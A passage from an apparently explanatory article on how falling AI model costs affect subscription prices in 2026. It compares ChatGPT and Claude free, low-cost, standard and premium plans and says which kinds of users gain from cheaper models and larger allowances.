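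Cheap models also make it easier for a new company to compete. A rival could serve the light subscriber in the example with Sonnet at API prices for 48 cents a month, charge $5 and have $4.52 left for everything else. It would need to attract people who are used to ChatGPT or Claude, and it would have the usual problem of heavy users signing up too. But a cheap plan with a low usage limit looks quite feasible, and OpenAI already sells one for $8.

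A subscriber who doesn't need the latest performance may be able to switch to a free plan instead of waiting for a price cut. In September 2026, people on ChatGPT's free plan could use GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that matched a far more expensive one in Epoch AI's 725-fold example. Claude's free plan includes Sonnet, the model family that both subscribers in the example pay $20 to use.

The fee for Plus hasn't changed, but people who ask a few questions a day can now get what Plus offered a few years ago for $8 or for free. They may have to accept advertisements, stricter limits and fewer features. The free plan may also give the model less time to reason than it had in the tests, and Luna's scores fall sharply at low effort.

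### Who benefits

Heavy users of OpenAI's $100 and $500 plans had the most visible gain in 2026, because their allowance for Work and Codex doubled at the same fee. Someone who used all of the old allowance and now uses all of the new one pays half as much per unit of use. The change in December may have reversed some of this gain. OpenAI also warns that a doubled allowance doesn't guarantee twice as many finished tasks, since a better model or a higher reasoning effort can use up the extra allowance.

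Small companies gained from lower seat fees, as did developers on Claude's larger plans who needed the API credits. Larger companies on metered contracts benefit when token prices fall, but they pay for every extra token their employees use.

People on free plans get better models. OpenAI and Anthropic may also be keeping part of the saving from lower costs, but neither publishes the margin on its subscriptions, so outsiders can't tell how much.

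Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus or Claude Pro benefit mainly through better models, which are worth a lot to someone who gives them difficult work. But Claude Pro doesn't include Anthropic's best model, Fable, which requires paid credits or a $100 plan. A Plus subscriber who asks only everyday questions gets little from the better models and pays the same as in 2023. They could save $144 a year by moving to Go, or $240 by moving to the free plan.
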